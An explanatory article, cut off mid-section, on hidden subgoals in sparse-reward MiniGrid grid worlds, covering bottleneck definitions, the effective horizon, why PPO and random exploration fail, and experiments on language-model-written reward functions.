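# Hidden subgoals in sparse-reward grid worlds, and the rewards language models write for them

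## Grid tasks, learning agents and rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings (the environment) change, and it receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, the agent shifts towards behaviour that produced more reward. Nobody demonstrates the right moves, so the designer steers the agent almost entirely through the reward, and a badly chosen reward can leave the agent with nothing to learn from.

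That happens easily in tasks with several steps in a fixed order. Suppose an agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and walk to a square on the far side, and is rewarded only for reaching the square. Researchers call such a reward sparse because it is zero on almost every step and positive only when the task is completed. Picking up the key is then a hidden subgoal, an event that the task requires but the environment neither rewards nor signals. A person guesses at once what the key is for, and a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text, often can too. Researchers have therefore begun to ask such models to write rewards for the steps in between. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried this on nine small grid tasks in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, which supplies much of the controlled evidence on when it works.

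### One task from start to finish

The key-and-door task is called DoorKey in MiniGrid, an open-source collection of grid worlds that the non-profit Farama Foundation maintains. A wall divides the grid into two rooms. The agent and the key start in one room, a green goal square is in the other, and a locked door connects the two.

The state is the complete situation at one moment, including where the agent stands and which way it faces, whether the key is on the floor or in the agent's hand, and whether the door is open, closed or locked. The agent never sees all of this. It gets an observation of the 7×7 tiles in front of it, with three numbers per tile for the object's type, colour and condition. *RIDE* (2020), a paper on exploration in these worlds, notes that walls and closed doors block the view. In DoorKey, the goal square therefore usually stays out of sight until the door is open.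 Some researchers compensate by giving the agent a memory. In *ELLA*, for example, Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh (2021) feed the whole sequence of past observations into the agent's network, rather than only the latest one.

At every step the agent picks one of seven actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle, or done. Toggle opens a door directly in front of the agent, but a locked door opens only if the agent holds the key of the right colour. DoorKey doesn't require "drop" or "done", but both stay available, and an untrained agent will try them as readily as the others. Turning also takes a step, and the agent must turn to face a key beside it before picking it up.

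One attempt at the task is an episode. It ends when the agent reaches the green square or when it has used up the step limit, T. MiniGrid then draws a new layout, so the agent cannot get by on a memorised route. According to the Farama Foundation's *Door Key* page, an agent that reaches the goal at step t earns

reward = 1 − 0.9 · t/T

and an agent that runs out of time earns 0. There is no payment along the way. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) spells this out for DoorKey: the agent gets nothing for the key and nothing for unlocking the door. On the 8×8 version, where T is 640, finishing at step 20 earns about 0.97, finishing at step 100 earns 0.86, and finishing on the very last step earns 0.1.

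The agent's way of choosing is its policy, a rule that takes in an observation and gives a probability for each of the seven actions. Learning means changing the policy, and the thing to be maximised is the return, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode with later rewards counted for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ the reward at the second, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number a little below 1. Wang and colleagues set it to 0.99. Over the length of a grid task, this discounting reduces the value of a late success more than the environment's own penalty for slowness does. In DoorKey 8×8, the discounted value at the first step is about 0.80 for finishing at step 20 and only about 0.32 for finishing at step 100, although the raw rewards differ by only about a tenth. For a success on the last permitted step, it is less than 0.001.

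Most of the experiments on these tasks train the policy with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard learning algorithm. PPO lets the agent play for a while, then compares the reward that followed each action with the agent's prediction. It makes an action more likely if the reward was higher than predicted and less likely if it was lower.

### The nine tasks

Wang and colleagues chose nine MiniGrid tasks, ranging from two that involve only navigation to a maze with keys hidden in boxes. For each task, the table lists the steps required, MiniGrid's default step limit, and the number of successive subgoals Wang and colleagues assign.

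| Task | What the agent must do | Step limit | Subgoals, as Wang and colleagues count them |
|---|---|---|---|
| LavaGap-S5 | Pass through the gap in a strip of lava, reach the green square | 100 | 2 |
| DoorKey 5×5 | Pick up the key, unlock the door, reach the green square | 250 | 3 |
| DoorKey 8×8 | The same in a larger grid | 640 | 3 |
| UnlockPickup | Pick up the key, unlock the door, drop the key, pick up the box in the next room | 288 | 4 |
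| KeyCorridor-S3R1 | Open the door to the key's room, pick up the key, unlock the other door, drop the key, pick up the ball | 270 | 3 |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | Pick up the ball in front of the door, drop it elsewhere, pick up the key, unlock the door, drop the key, pick up the box | 576 | 4 |
| FourRooms | Walk through gaps in the walls to the green square | 100 | 1 |
| MultiRoom-N6 | Open five doors one after another, reach the green square in the sixth room | 120 | 1 |
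| ObstructedMaze-2Dlh | Open a box, take the key inside, unlock the door of the same colour, drop the key, pick up the blue ball | 576 | 4 |

*Interesting Object, Curious Agent* (2021), whose agents trained on many of the same tasks, gives the same limits for DoorKey 8×8, UnlockPickup, BlockedUnlockPickup, MultiRoom-N6 and ObstructedMaze-2Dlh. It also gives 270 steps for KeyCorridor-S3R3, which has three rows of rooms. Wang and colleagues used the version with one row, which has the same limit because MiniGrid's code computes it from the size of the rooms and ignores the number of rows. The limits for LavaGap, FourRooms and the small DoorKey are also the defaults in the code.

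The steps need more care than the limits because the documentation is not fully consistent about them. Dropping the key is the easiest step to miss. An agent in MiniGrid can carry only one object at a time, so in KeyCorridor, as *Sparsely Changing Latent States for Prediction and Planning in Partially Observable Domains* (2021) explains, it must put the key down after unlocking the door before it can pick up the ball. The same rule applies to the boxes in UnlockPickup and BlockedUnlockPickup. The task descriptions on the Farama Foundation's *Blocked Unlock Pickup* and *Key Corridor* pages are correct, but the action tables on both pages wrongly list "drop" and "toggle" as unused. KeyCorridor requires both actions, and in BlockedUnlockPickup the agent must move a ball out of the way and open a door.

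Another difference is that KeyCorridor places the key in a side room behind a closed but unlocked door, whereas DoorKey places it in the agent's own room. The mission text ("pick up the [colour] ball") gives no hint of where to look, so the agent has to explore before it can attempt the apparent first step, getting the key.

FourRooms and MultiRoom-N6 make quite different demands on the agent. In FourRooms, open gaps join the rooms, and MiniGrid places both the agent and the goal at random, so they can start side by side. In MultiRoom-N6, six rooms form a chain, and the agent must open every door between them. The doors are closed but not locked. The agent has 120 steps, and each room can be up to ten tiles across, which is the tightest step limit of the nine tasks for the distance involved. In LavaGap, touching the lava ends the episode at once with no reward.

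*Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance* (2025) explains the name ObstructedMaze-2Dlh. "2Dl" stands for two locked doors and "h" for a key hidden in a box. A final "b" would mean that a ball blocks a door, so the name implies that the agent in 2Dlh has no obstacle to clear. *Exploring through Random Curiosity with General Value Functions* (2022) makes the same distinction between 2Dlh and the harder 2Dlhb. However, *RIDE* describes balls in front of the doors of 2Dlh, and Wang and colleagues list "obstruction" among the task's difficulties. Both probably repeated the description of the maze family as a whole, whose full version does have the balls.

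The maze does give the agent a choice between two keys. *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020), which used the same family of mazes, describes the keys as different colours, each opening the door of its own colour, with the ball one room away from the start. The agent needs only one key and one door if it picks the right pair, but the wrong pair leads to a room without the ball.

The last column of the table is a poor guide to task length. MultiRoom-N6 counts as one subgoal, although the agent must get through five doors. UnlockPickup and BlockedUnlockPickup each count as four subgoals, although the second also requires the agent to pick up a ball and put it down elsewhere.

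### The experiment of Wang and colleagues

A language-model-designed reward is a short program that a language model writes from a description of the task. The program computes a reward after every step the agent takes, and the agent trains on this reward instead of the environment's own sparse reward.

The writer in the main experiment is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the company Anthropic. PPO does all the training, and the agent itself never consults the language model. Wang and colleagues compare five conditions:

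- No added reward: the agent trains on MiniGrid's sparse reward alone.
- One-shot reward: Haiku writes a reward function once and sees no training results.
- Refinement: Haiku writes a function, PPO trains an agent on it for 500 episodes (a probe run), and Haiku gets its code back together with the success rate, the average reward and a list of suspected faults. It can revise up to three times. The process stops early if a probe run reaches 95% success.
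- Hand-crafted reward: a person writes the function and tunes the size of the bonuses.
- Novelty bonus: the agent earns extra for reaching states unlike those it has seen before, whatever their use for the task. The method is Random Network Distillation, and in the main comparison its bonus has a fixed, untuned weight.

In every condition, a new agent then trains for 3,000 episodes. Wang and colleagues measure the success rate as the share of the last 100 episodes in which the agent completes the real task. They do not count added rewards, because an agent can collect many of them without ever reaching the goal, which would make a generous reward function look like a good one.

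Wang and colleagues repeat each run with ten seeds. A seed fixes the random numbers used in a run, so the ten runs are independent attempts, and the headline figure is their average. Ten is a small number when runs tend to either succeed or fail almost completely, because a single run switching from failure to success raises the average by about ten percentage points. In the language-model conditions, each seed also has its own reward function, so the spread between seeds reflects both chance in training and chance in what Haiku wrote. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues ran another experiment that crossed five reward functions with five training seeds.

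Two features of the design limit what the comparisons can show. First, refinement uses more training in total, up to 4,500 episodes against 3,000, so Wang and colleagues also gave the unshaped and one-shot conditions 4,500 episodes as a check. Second, the refinement instructions include a standing list of common faults to avoid, which the one-shot instructions lack, so a gap between the two could come entirely from the list rather than from the training results. To address this, they added a stricter comparison in which both conditions start from identical instructions and the same first reward function. They ran it on DoorKey 8×8 and KeyCorridor with three writers: Haiku, Anthropic's larger Claude Opus 5, and DeepSeek V4 Pro from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

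Training is also short by the standards of this field. At the default step limits, 3,000 episodes come to at most 1.9 million steps in DoorKey 8×8, 1.7 million in ObstructedMaze-2Dlh and 360,000 in MultiRoom-N6. *Interesting Object, Curious Agent* reports learning times from 5 million steps, for a task that ends once the agent has unlocked the door, to 200 million for ObstructedMaze-2Dlhb, and its agents had already practised exploring in other environments. So when an agent of Wang and colleagues scores near zero on one of the harder mazes, it has trained for a couple of million steps at most, and might have scored higher with more training.

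## What makes a subgoal hidden

How hard a task is to learn depends more on whether the agent is rewarded for the steps it cannot avoid than on how rare rewards are. Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) made this idea precise in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* by treating a task as a graph.

### The task as a graph

Each vertex of the graph is a state. Each edge is a transition, meaning one action that takes the agent from one state to the next, and the edge's weight is the reward for that transition. Reward density is the share of edges that pay more than the base reward, which is usually zero:

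reward density = edges that pay more than the base reward / all edges

A reward is sparse if its density is above 0 but far below 1. Molinghen and Lenaerts set no threshold, so we can use their definition to compare the sparsity of two tasks, but not to decide whether a single task is sparse.

A cut divides the states into two groups, with every start state in one and every goal state in the other. To reach the goal, the agent must take at least one of the edges that lead from the first group to the second. A bottleneck is a minimum cut, a cut with the fewest possible edges. If none of its edges gives more than the base reward, the bottleneck has zero-incentive dynamics, meaning that the agent must cross it but gets no extra reward for doing so.

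To see this in DoorKey, take a single layout and leave the step counter out of the state. The states then fall into four regions:

- The key lies where MiniGrid put it, and the door is locked. Every episode starts here.
- The agent has moved the key, and the door is still locked.
- The door is unlocked, and the agent is still in the first room.
- The agent is in the doorway or the second room.

Each region contains many states, and the agent can wander inside it until the step limit, but few edges lead to the next region. The agent leaves the starting region by picking up the key. Unless the room is only one tile wide, it can do so from two to four sides, with one edge for each side. Unlocking the door is a single edge, because the agent must stand on the one tile in front of the door, face it, hold the key and toggle. Walking into the doorway is one movement but many edges in the graph,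 since by then the key may be in the agent's hand or on any free tile. Only the edges onto the green square give a reward.

The minimum cut is therefore the unlocking edge alone. That edge gives no reward, so DoorKey has a bottleneck with zero-incentive dynamics. An agent must pick up the key to finish, but in most layouts the strict definition does not count this as a bottleneck, because the key can be picked up from more than one side. Molinghen and Lenaerts also informally describe a bottleneck as the set of state-action pairs that directly complete a mandatory subtask, which includes picking up the key. This description works better for tasks with several mandatory steps in a row, since the strict definition keeps only the narrowest of them.

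Reward density is not necessarily related to whether a subgoal is hidden, or even to whether the task can be solved. Deleting the unlocking edge from DoorKey's graph would raise its reward density, because the graph would have one fewer unrewarded edge, but it would also make the task impossible.

Molinghen and Lenaerts ran a milder version of this test on a 5×5 grid with an exit on one side. The agent can move in four directions or stay put, which gives 101 transitions, and the three that lead to the exit are rewarded. The density is 3/101, or 2.97%. They then disabled up to four of the unrewarded transitions, one after another, which raised the density to 3/97, or 3.09%. An agent moving at random for 200,000 steps, in episodes of 12, 13 or 14 steps, found the exit less often as the density rose. (One sentence in the paper reverses this relation, but the figure caption is correct.) The change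 in density is tiny and the agent doesn't learn, so the experiment doesn't show how large the effect might be elsewhere. It is still a counterexample, which is enough to show that density alone cannot rank tasks by difficulty.

### Unrewarded, out of sight or unknown

Researchers use "hidden" for several different situations, and a subgoal can be hidden in one way and obvious in another.

A subgoal is unrewarded if the agent gets no reward for completing it. This depends only on the reward function, so picking up a key can be unrewarded even when the agent can see the key. MultiGrid, a collection of grid worlds for several agents, includes a hallway of locked rooms where the agents get a reward for each door they unlock, so unlocking is not hidden in this sense. An unrewarded subgoal is also different from a sparse reward. A large empty room with a distant goal has a sparse reward but no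 intermediate step to hide. If a designer scattered coins all over DoorKey and rewarded the agent for collecting each one, the reward would no longer be sparse, but picking up the key would still be unrewarded.

A subgoal is hidden if the object it involves is missing from the agent's observation. The Farama Foundation's page *Obstructed Maze Dlhb* uses the word this way for keys inside boxes. A bonus for getting the key doesn't help the agent find it, because the agent receives the bonus only after opening the right box. A memory of past observations doesn't help either if the agent has never seen the key.

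A subgoal is unknown if the agent, or the person setting the task, has no list of the required steps. Each MiniGrid task has a mission text. DoorKey's mentions the key, the door and the goal in the right order, while KeyCorridor's mentions only the ball. Wang and colleagues' agents receive the grid of tiles but not the text, so even in DoorKey they aren't told what the key is for. The reward functions, however, can read the agent's coordinates, what it is carrying and a short description of the latest event, such as a door opening, so they can detect subgoals that the agent is never told about.

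| Task | Step | Does the step pay? | Can the agent see the object first? | Does the mission text mention it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | Pick up the key | No | Yes, it is in the agent's room | Yes |
| KeyCorridor | Pick up the key | No | No, it is behind a closed door | No |
| ObstructedMaze-2Dlh | Take the key from a box | No | No, only the box | No |
| MultiGrid's locked hallway | Unlock a door | Yes | Yes, the doors line the hallway | Yes |

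Many methods for tasks with several steps assume that someone already knows the steps. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Automatically Learning to Compose Subtasks* (2024) compares a new method with five others that also start with a list of subtasks and a function that identifies each subtask when the agent first completes it in an episode. Plain Q-learning, a basic learning algorithm, is the only method in the comparison that doesn't use the list or the function.

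*Learning Hidden Subgoals under Temporal Ordering Constraints in Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Fekri, 2024) removes most of this help. Its motivating example is a robot that must collect a diamond in a limited number of steps. The robot has to recharge, then fetch either a board or a wheel to cross a river, and then take the diamond. It sees only its immediate surroundings and doesn't know that there is a river. Its only feedback is a success or failure label at the end of each episode.

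Their method looks for states that distinguish successful episodes from failed ones. A network learns to give such states a high score. To make the score also reflect the order of the states, the method keeps only the first visit to each state in an episode and samples early states more often than late ones. As a result, the next subgoal tends to score highest. The method adds this state to a tree of known subgoals and gives the agent a bonus for reaching the states in the tree in the right order. With the bonus, the agent gets past the known subgoals more often, which produces the episodes needed to find the next one. The search ends when the tree accounts for every success so far.

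Xu and Fekri measured how many episodes the method needed to find all the subgoals of one task in each of three grid domains. It needed about 18,000, 32,000 and 34,000, while a version that stopped adjusting its exploration after the first stage needed about 39,000, 56,000 and 50,000. Finding and rewarding one subgoal thus makes the next one easier to find.

However, the method needs a set number of successful episodes, 80 in these experiments, before it can look for a subgoal. Xu and Fekri acknowledge that it fails in games like Montezuma's Revenge, where some key states lie thousands of actions away. The agent also has slightly more help than the problem description suggests, because the algorithm takes as input a diagram of the order of the subgoals, with names but no locations. The algorithm uses the diagram to name the states it has found, and it starts again if its tree grows deeper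 than the diagram allows.

### What missing and late payment do to learning

Molinghen and Lenaerts tested how unrewarded subgoals affect learning in the Laser Learning Environment, a grid world in which several agents must cooperate. Coloured laser beams cross the map. An agent can safely block a beam of its own colour, which lets the others walk past, but it dies if it enters a beam of another colour. The reward is +1 for collecting a gem or reaching the exit and −1 for a death, which also ends the episode. The team must get past the lasers to finish, but it earns no reward for doing so.

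Five methods were each trained for 4 million steps with 16 seeds on a map with four agents and three lasers. VDN, QMIX and QPLEX are general learning methods for teams, while MASER and HAVEN also look for subgoals by themselves. MASER picks out promising states by their expected return, and HAVEN has a high-level policy that sets subgoals for the individual agents. Earlier work had found that VDN and QMIX could not complete the map. In this experiment, MASER and HAVEN did no better than VDN.

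All five methods solved the same map once the agents earned a reward for crossing the lasers, so the map itself was probably not too hard for them. Molinghen and Lenaerts suspect that MASER and HAVEN can identify a subgoal only if some reward already points to it. That fits how MASER works, because it is guided by expected return, which is of little use when every return so far has been close to zero. The researchers did not check which states the two methods chose as subgoals, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

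Their next experiment varied when the reward for crossing a laser arrived. On a smaller map with two lasers, the team of agents earned a reward the first time in an episode that each agent crossed each laser, and received it 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 steps later. If the episode ended first, the team received the reward then, so only the timing differed between delays. The reward was added through potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. VDN trained for 300,000 steps with 30 seeds per setting. Agents rewarded immediately learned much faster than agents given no reward for crossing, but the policy got worse as the delay grew, even over these few steps.

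A delayed reward is still easier to learn from than none. Molinghen and Lenaerts use the term delayed-incentive dynamics for cases where a subgoal is rewarded late, for instance because a person has to approve the work first. In DoorKey, the only reward is at the green square, so picking up the key helps only if the agent also gets everything after it right. An agent that picks up the key and then wanders about until the step limit gets nothing, whereas a delayed reward for the key would arrive whatever the agent did in the meantime. *MDP Playground* (Rajan and colleagues, 2019) also has separate settings for reward delay, the length of the required sequence and reward density.

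The laser results may not carry over to a single agent in DoorKey. Crossing a beam requires one agent to stand in the right place while another walks past, and both are still learning. The laser experiments also used VDN rather than PPO. Agents that received the added reward also received an extra input, a count of the steps since the agent had crossed each laser, so part of their advantage over agents without the reward may come from that information. This does not affect the comparison between delays, because every delayed version used the same counters.

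Molinghen and Lenaerts conclude that no existing method can find unrewarded subtasks, but their supplementary test is more encouraging for single agents. They let agents explore a very simple map at random for a million steps, built a graph of the states visited, and searched it for narrow connections between well-connected areas, without using any reward. With one agent, this located the bottleneck very well. The signal was weaker with two agents and gone with three, and computing time grew exponentially with the number of agents. Both problems arise because the number of states multiplies with every agent. In DoorKey, the state also includes the key's position and the door's condition, so even a single agent faces these problems to some extent. The search can also find a bottleneck only after the agent has crossed it, since the graph contains only transitions that have occurred.

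### Tasks that fit the definition badly

FourRooms has a sparse reward, and according to the Farama Foundation's *Four Rooms* page, the agent has nothing to get through but gaps in the walls on its way to the green goal square. Whether those gaps form a bottleneck depends on where the episode starts. If the agent and the goal are in different rooms, there are always two routes, and a cut has to block both. It can do so with two unrewarded transitions, one through a gap on each route, so the bottleneck has zero-incentive dynamics even though the agent doesn't have to use any particular gap. If the definition covers every possible start, it includes starts right beside the goal, and the only remaining cut is the last step onto the green square, which earns a reward. Under that definition, FourRooms has no hidden subgoal, and it is difficult only because the goal can be far away and out of sight.

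A fixed start and goal make the two routes easier to handle. In *STO-RL*, Gu, Pan and colleagues (2026) assume that every successful attempt passes through the same subgoals in the same order. Their version of FourRooms seems to break this assumption, because an agent starts in the top-left room, ends in the bottom-right one, and can go through either of the other two. They asked ChatGPT 5.0 to divide the map into stages, and it put both of those rooms and all four gaps into a single middle stage. Every route then has the same three stages, and a reward based on them treats the two routes alike. The same grouping would work for the robot's choice between the board and the wheel, with "has something to cross the river with" as the subgoal.

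MultiRoom-N6 raises the opposite problem. The agent must go through all five doors, so each is a bottleneck, but opening one brings no reward. Wang and colleagues count only one subgoal here, which makes sense if a subgoal is a distinct kind of achievement, such as getting a key, and opening another door is not a new kind. This way of counting is bad for designing a reward, because a reward with a single subgoal is given only at the green square, as the sparse reward already is.

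It is also unclear whether a passage should count as a subgoal in the same sense as a key. Xu and Fekri describe a map with a red ball in one room, a blue and a green ball in the next, and an open corridor in between. The agent has to pick up the red ball, then the blue one, then the green one. Their method finds four key states instead of three, because every successful agent also goes through the corridor, and it cannot tell which state is the corridor and which is the blue ball. They argue that no refinement would solve this as long as the agent learns only whether it succeeded. This is a serious problem for naming the subgoals, but it matters much less for rewarding progress, because the agent has to go through the corridor just as it has to pick up the balls.

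The steps also need not have a fixed order. *An Overview of Environmental Features that Impact Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Catacora Ocana, Capobianco and Nardi, 2023) uses the term "partially ordered subtasks" for steps that the environment neither rewards nor signals. The agent must complete all of them but can do so in different orders. In the paper's example, an agent has to learn both to swim and to climb. A novelty bonus may lead it to learn to swim, but it may then forget how while it learns to climb. Molinghen and Lenaerts point out that this argument is theoretical, with no experiment to support it.

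Partially ordered subtasks and zero-incentive dynamics both leave subtasks unrewarded, and Molinghen and Lenaerts treat them as two names for one phenomenon. But a free order also changes the graph. If an agent can complete n subtasks in any order, it may complete a given one with any of the 2ⁿ⁻¹ combinations of the others already done. A subtask that would be a single edge in a fixed sequence therefore becomes at least 2 edges if there are two subtasks and at least 16 if there are five. The subtask is still compulsory, but it is less likely to be the minimum cut as the number of subtasks grows.

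BlockedUnlockPickup is a mild case of this among the nine tasks, since the agent can pick up the key before or after moving the ball away from the door. Picking up the key first is a detour because the agent must put it down again to move the ball. A bonus for the first key pickup would reward either order, including the detour.

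## Why random exploration and novelty bonuses miss the subgoals

A new agent picks its actions more or less at random, so at first it can complete hidden subgoals only by luck, and it needs all of that luck in a single episode. Suppose an agent that has reached stage i gets through it by random behaviour with probability pᵢ. An episode with n stages then succeeds with probability

P = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ

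Two invented examples show how fast this product shrinks. With three stages at probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, one episode in 100 succeeds on average, so an agent can expect about 30 successes in 3,000 episodes. With six stages at 0.1 each, one episode in a million succeeds, and the chance of even one success in 3,000 episodes is about 0.3%. If each episode lasts 640 steps, the agent needs an average of 640 million steps to first reach the goal.

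None of the six stages is hard by itself, since a random agent gets through the first in one episode out of ten. But under random behaviour, the time needed for the whole chain is the product of the times for the separate stages. If the agent can learn one stage at a time, the total is roughly their sum. Manela and Biess (2020) make this argument in *Curriculum Learning with Hindsight Experience Replay for Sequential Object Manipulation Tasks* for a simulated hand that has to grab a ball before it can throw it. For the six stages above, the product is a million episodes and the sum is about 60. The second figure is rough, and it applies only if the agent gets some signal at the end of each stage, which a sparse reward doesn't provide.

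Researchers have sometimes avoided the problem by removing a stage. As Manela and Biess point out, in an earlier experiment on picking up a box and placing it somewhere, half of the episodes started with the box already in the gripper. If a random agent succeeds at each stage one time in ten, this raises its overall success rate from 1% to 5.5%.

### What PPO can learn from failure

PPO learns from the difference between actual and predicted rewards. In a sparse-reward task, every failed episode has a reward of exactly 0, so the predictions soon settle near 0 everywhere, whether or not the agent is holding the key. Further failures then produce almost no difference to learn from, and PPO gets no signal that "pick up" is more useful in front of the key than in front of a wall.

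The agent also stays random while it receives no reward. PPO usually includes an entropy bonus, a term that favours unpredictable choices to keep the policy from settling on one action too early. Wang and colleagues give it a weight of 0.1. As long as all rewards are zero, this term is the only steady influence on the policy, pushing it towards choosing all seven actions equally often.

*DISCOVER* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2025), a paper on choosing practice goals for sparse-reward tasks, describes the same difficulty in general terms. Standard methods must find the reward by chance before they can make progress, and this becomes less likely as the task gets longer.

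A first success helps less than one might expect. PPO passes credit for a reward back to earlier actions, but in the usual version the credit is multiplied by γλ for each step back, where γ is the discount factor and λ is a similar setting. With the values that Wang and colleagues use, γλ is 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94. While the predictions are still zero, an action 20 steps before the goal gets 29% as much credit as the final step, an action 50 steps before it gets 5%, and one 100 steps before it gets 0.2%. Picking up the key comes first in DoorKey, so it gets the least credit of the three subgoals. PPO also trains on each batch of experience only briefly (here two passes over 512 steps) before discarding it. A lucky episode therefore changes the policy only slightly, and many batches without any reward may follow.

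### From the worst case to the effective horizon

In a deterministic task, where the same action in the same state always has the same result, the search takes longest when only one sequence of actions earns a reward. With A actions and T steps there are A^T sequences, and trying a wrong one rules out only that one. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) proves that in this case an algorithm needs about T · A^T / 2 steps for an even chance of finding the best policy. With six actions and sequences of 100 steps, that is about 3 × 10⁷⁹ steps. MiniGrid's seven actions and the 640-step limit of DoorKey 8×8 allow roughly 10⁵⁴¹ different sequences.

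DoorKey is far easier than this, because a very large number of those sequences succeed. The agent can turn in circles, bump into walls, or drop the key and pick it up again, and still reach the goal. Different sequences also often lead to the same state, and the 8×8 layout that Laidlaw and colleagues analysed has only 9,240 states.

They wanted a measure that takes this into account, and built it around a simple algorithm called Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP). GORP works out the best action for the first step of the episode, fixes it, moves on to the second step, and so on. At each step it does the following:

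1. It lists every possible sequence of the next k actions. If k is 1, these are just the individual actions.
2. For each sequence, it plays m episodes. Each one repeats the actions fixed so far, then follows the sequence, then continues at random to the end.
3. It averages the total reward over the m episodes.
4. It fixes the first action of the sequence with the highest average.

GORP makes T decisions, each of which requires m episodes of T steps for each of A^k sequences. The total number of steps is

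T² · A^k · m = T² · A^(k + log_A m)

The effective horizon, H, is the smallest value of k + log_A m at which GORP has at least an even chance of finding the best policy. It replaces T in the exponent of the worst-case bound. In the task where only one sequence earns a reward, H is about as large as T, so the bound is hardly better. In most of the tasks Laidlaw and colleagues examined, H is much smaller than T.

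The number of random episodes that GORP needs depends on how clearly the best action stands out. Leaving out a slowly growing factor, their bound for k = 1 comes to

m ≈ Q · V / Δ²

Here Q is the average total reward if the agent takes a given action and then behaves at random, V is the total reward under the best possible play, and Δ is the gap in Q between the best action and the next best. Suppose V is 1 and one random continuation in 100 succeeds after the best action. If no other action ever leads to success, Δ is 0.01 and m is about 100. But a random agent will often undo a wrong turn, so the second-best action may be almost as good. If it leads to success 0.9% of the time, Δ is only 0.001 and m rises to about 10,000. Early in DoorKey, random play rarely succeeds, and a single turn towards the key barely changes the odds.

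Laidlaw and colleagues calculated upper bounds on H for 155 tasks from Atari games, Procgen (a set of computer-generated games) and MiniGrid. For DoorKey they got 3.6 at 5×5, 5.0 at 6×6, 6.6 at 8×8 and 14.1 at 16×16. For KeyCorridor they got 4.1 with one row of rooms (S3R1), 4.7 with two rows, 5.5 with three, and 9.1 in a version with larger rooms (S4R3). Their version of these tasks has six actions, so each additional unit of H multiplies the bound on the number of steps by six. For DoorKey, that bound is 6 million steps at 5×5, 1.3 billion at 8×8 and about 10¹⁵ at 16×16. The subgoals are the same at every size, but the probability of getting through each stage by chance falls as the grid grows.

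They also found that setting k to 1 is enough in about two-thirds of the 155 tasks, including all the DoorKey and KeyCorridor layouts they examined. In these tasks, the action that looks best when the agent behaves randomly afterwards is also the best action for an expert. Random behaviour therefore does favour the right action, but the signal is so weak that an algorithm needs a huge number of episodes to detect it.

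The effective horizon predicts well how many steps PPO needs. Across the tasks that PPO solved, its bound has a rank correlation of 0.81 with PPO's steps, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case bound. It is typically off by a factor of 31, compared with about 70 billion for the worst-case bound. The effective horizon also changes with the reward, so it can predict some of the effect of shaping.

For the larger DoorKey, the absolute numbers are still much too pessimistic. PPO solved the 8×8 layout in 835,000 steps, about 1,600 times fewer than the bound. One likely reason is that PPO trains a neural network, so what it learns in one state carries over to similar states, while GORP starts again at every step. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge this limit and report that in the game Pong, PPO needed fewer than 500,000 steps and GORP more than 80 million. The measure also ignores the difficulty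 that delayed rewards cause for PPO. GORP adds up the reward of the whole episode without discounting, so the timing of a reward makes no difference, whereas in the laser experiments of Molinghen and Lenaerts a delay of a few steps already made learning worse. The effective horizon is therefore better for ranking tasks than for estimating how much training they need.

### PPO without any added reward

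The table compares these values with Wang and colleagues' PPO runs on the sparse reward alone. It omits ObstructedMaze-2Dlh because Laidlaw and colleagues analysed only smaller mazes in that family.

| Task | States in one layout | Effective horizon (upper bound) | Steps PPO needed to find the best policy in one layout | Success rate of PPO on changing layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaGap-S5 | 21 | 1.8 | 37,000 | 64.4% |
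| DoorKey 5×5 | 265 | 3.6 | 70,000 | 99.8% |
| KeyCorridor-S3R1 | 169 | 4.1 | 331,000 | 11.7% |
| FourRooms | 1,040 | 5.1 | over 5 million | 27.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 17,200 | 5.3 | 600,000 | 0.1% |
| DoorKey 8×8 | 9,240 | 6.6 | 835,000 | 2.3% |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 510,000 | 10.4 | 1.8 million | 0.0% |
| MultiRoom-N6 | 11,200 | 24.8 | over 5 million | 0.0% |

The effective horizon puts the tasks in nearly the right order, with only three neighbouring pairs swapped: LavaGap and DoorKey 5×5, KeyCorridor and FourRooms, and UnlockPickup and DoorKey 8×8. That is good agreement for eight tasks and two quite different experiments.

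The two columns on PPO look harder to reconcile. On DoorKey 8×8, Laidlaw and colleagues found that PPO learned the best policy for one layout in 835,000 steps, but Wang and colleagues' agents succeeded in only 2.3% of their last episodes with up to 1.9 million steps. The main difference is probably the layout. Laidlaw and colleagues kept it fixed, so memorising one sequence of actions was enough, whereas Wang and colleagues' agents met a new layout in every episode. The experiments also differed in that Laidlaw and colleagues limited episodes to 100 steps, used an entropy weight of 0.01 instead of 0.1, and reported the better of two PPO settings. We can't tell how much each difference contributed.

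All ten agents occasionally reached the goal, and their success rates varied little around the mean of 2.3% (a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points). At that rate, an agent succeeds about once in 43 episodes. If the other 42 run to the 640-step limit, there is one success in roughly 50 batches of experience. Over a whole run, an agent succeeding this often would reach the goal about 70 times, yet PPO still had not learned a reliable policy. The wait for the first success is therefore only part of the problem. Successes this rare also seem to be too few to outweigh the entropy bonus and the many failures in between, though nobody has tested this explanation.

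More training helped a little. With 4,500 episodes instead of 3,000, the success rate rose from 2.3% to 4.7% on DoorKey 8×8 and from 11.7% to 12.9% on KeyCorridor. The doubling on DoorKey 8×8 could be the start of real learning, and a longer run might have shown whether it was. PPO alone doesn't solve either task in a few thousand episodes, but it does solve DoorKey 5×5, which has the same subgoals as DoorKey 8×8.

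### Paying the agent to explore

The standard remedy is to reward the agent for exploring. A bonus for reaching unfamiliar states encourages it to leave the part of the grid it has already visited, and gives PPO a reward signal to learn from in every episode.

The simplest version counts visits. Each time the agent enters a state s, the algorithm increases the count N(s) by one and pays a bonus that shrinks as the count grows, typically

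bonus = β / √N(s)

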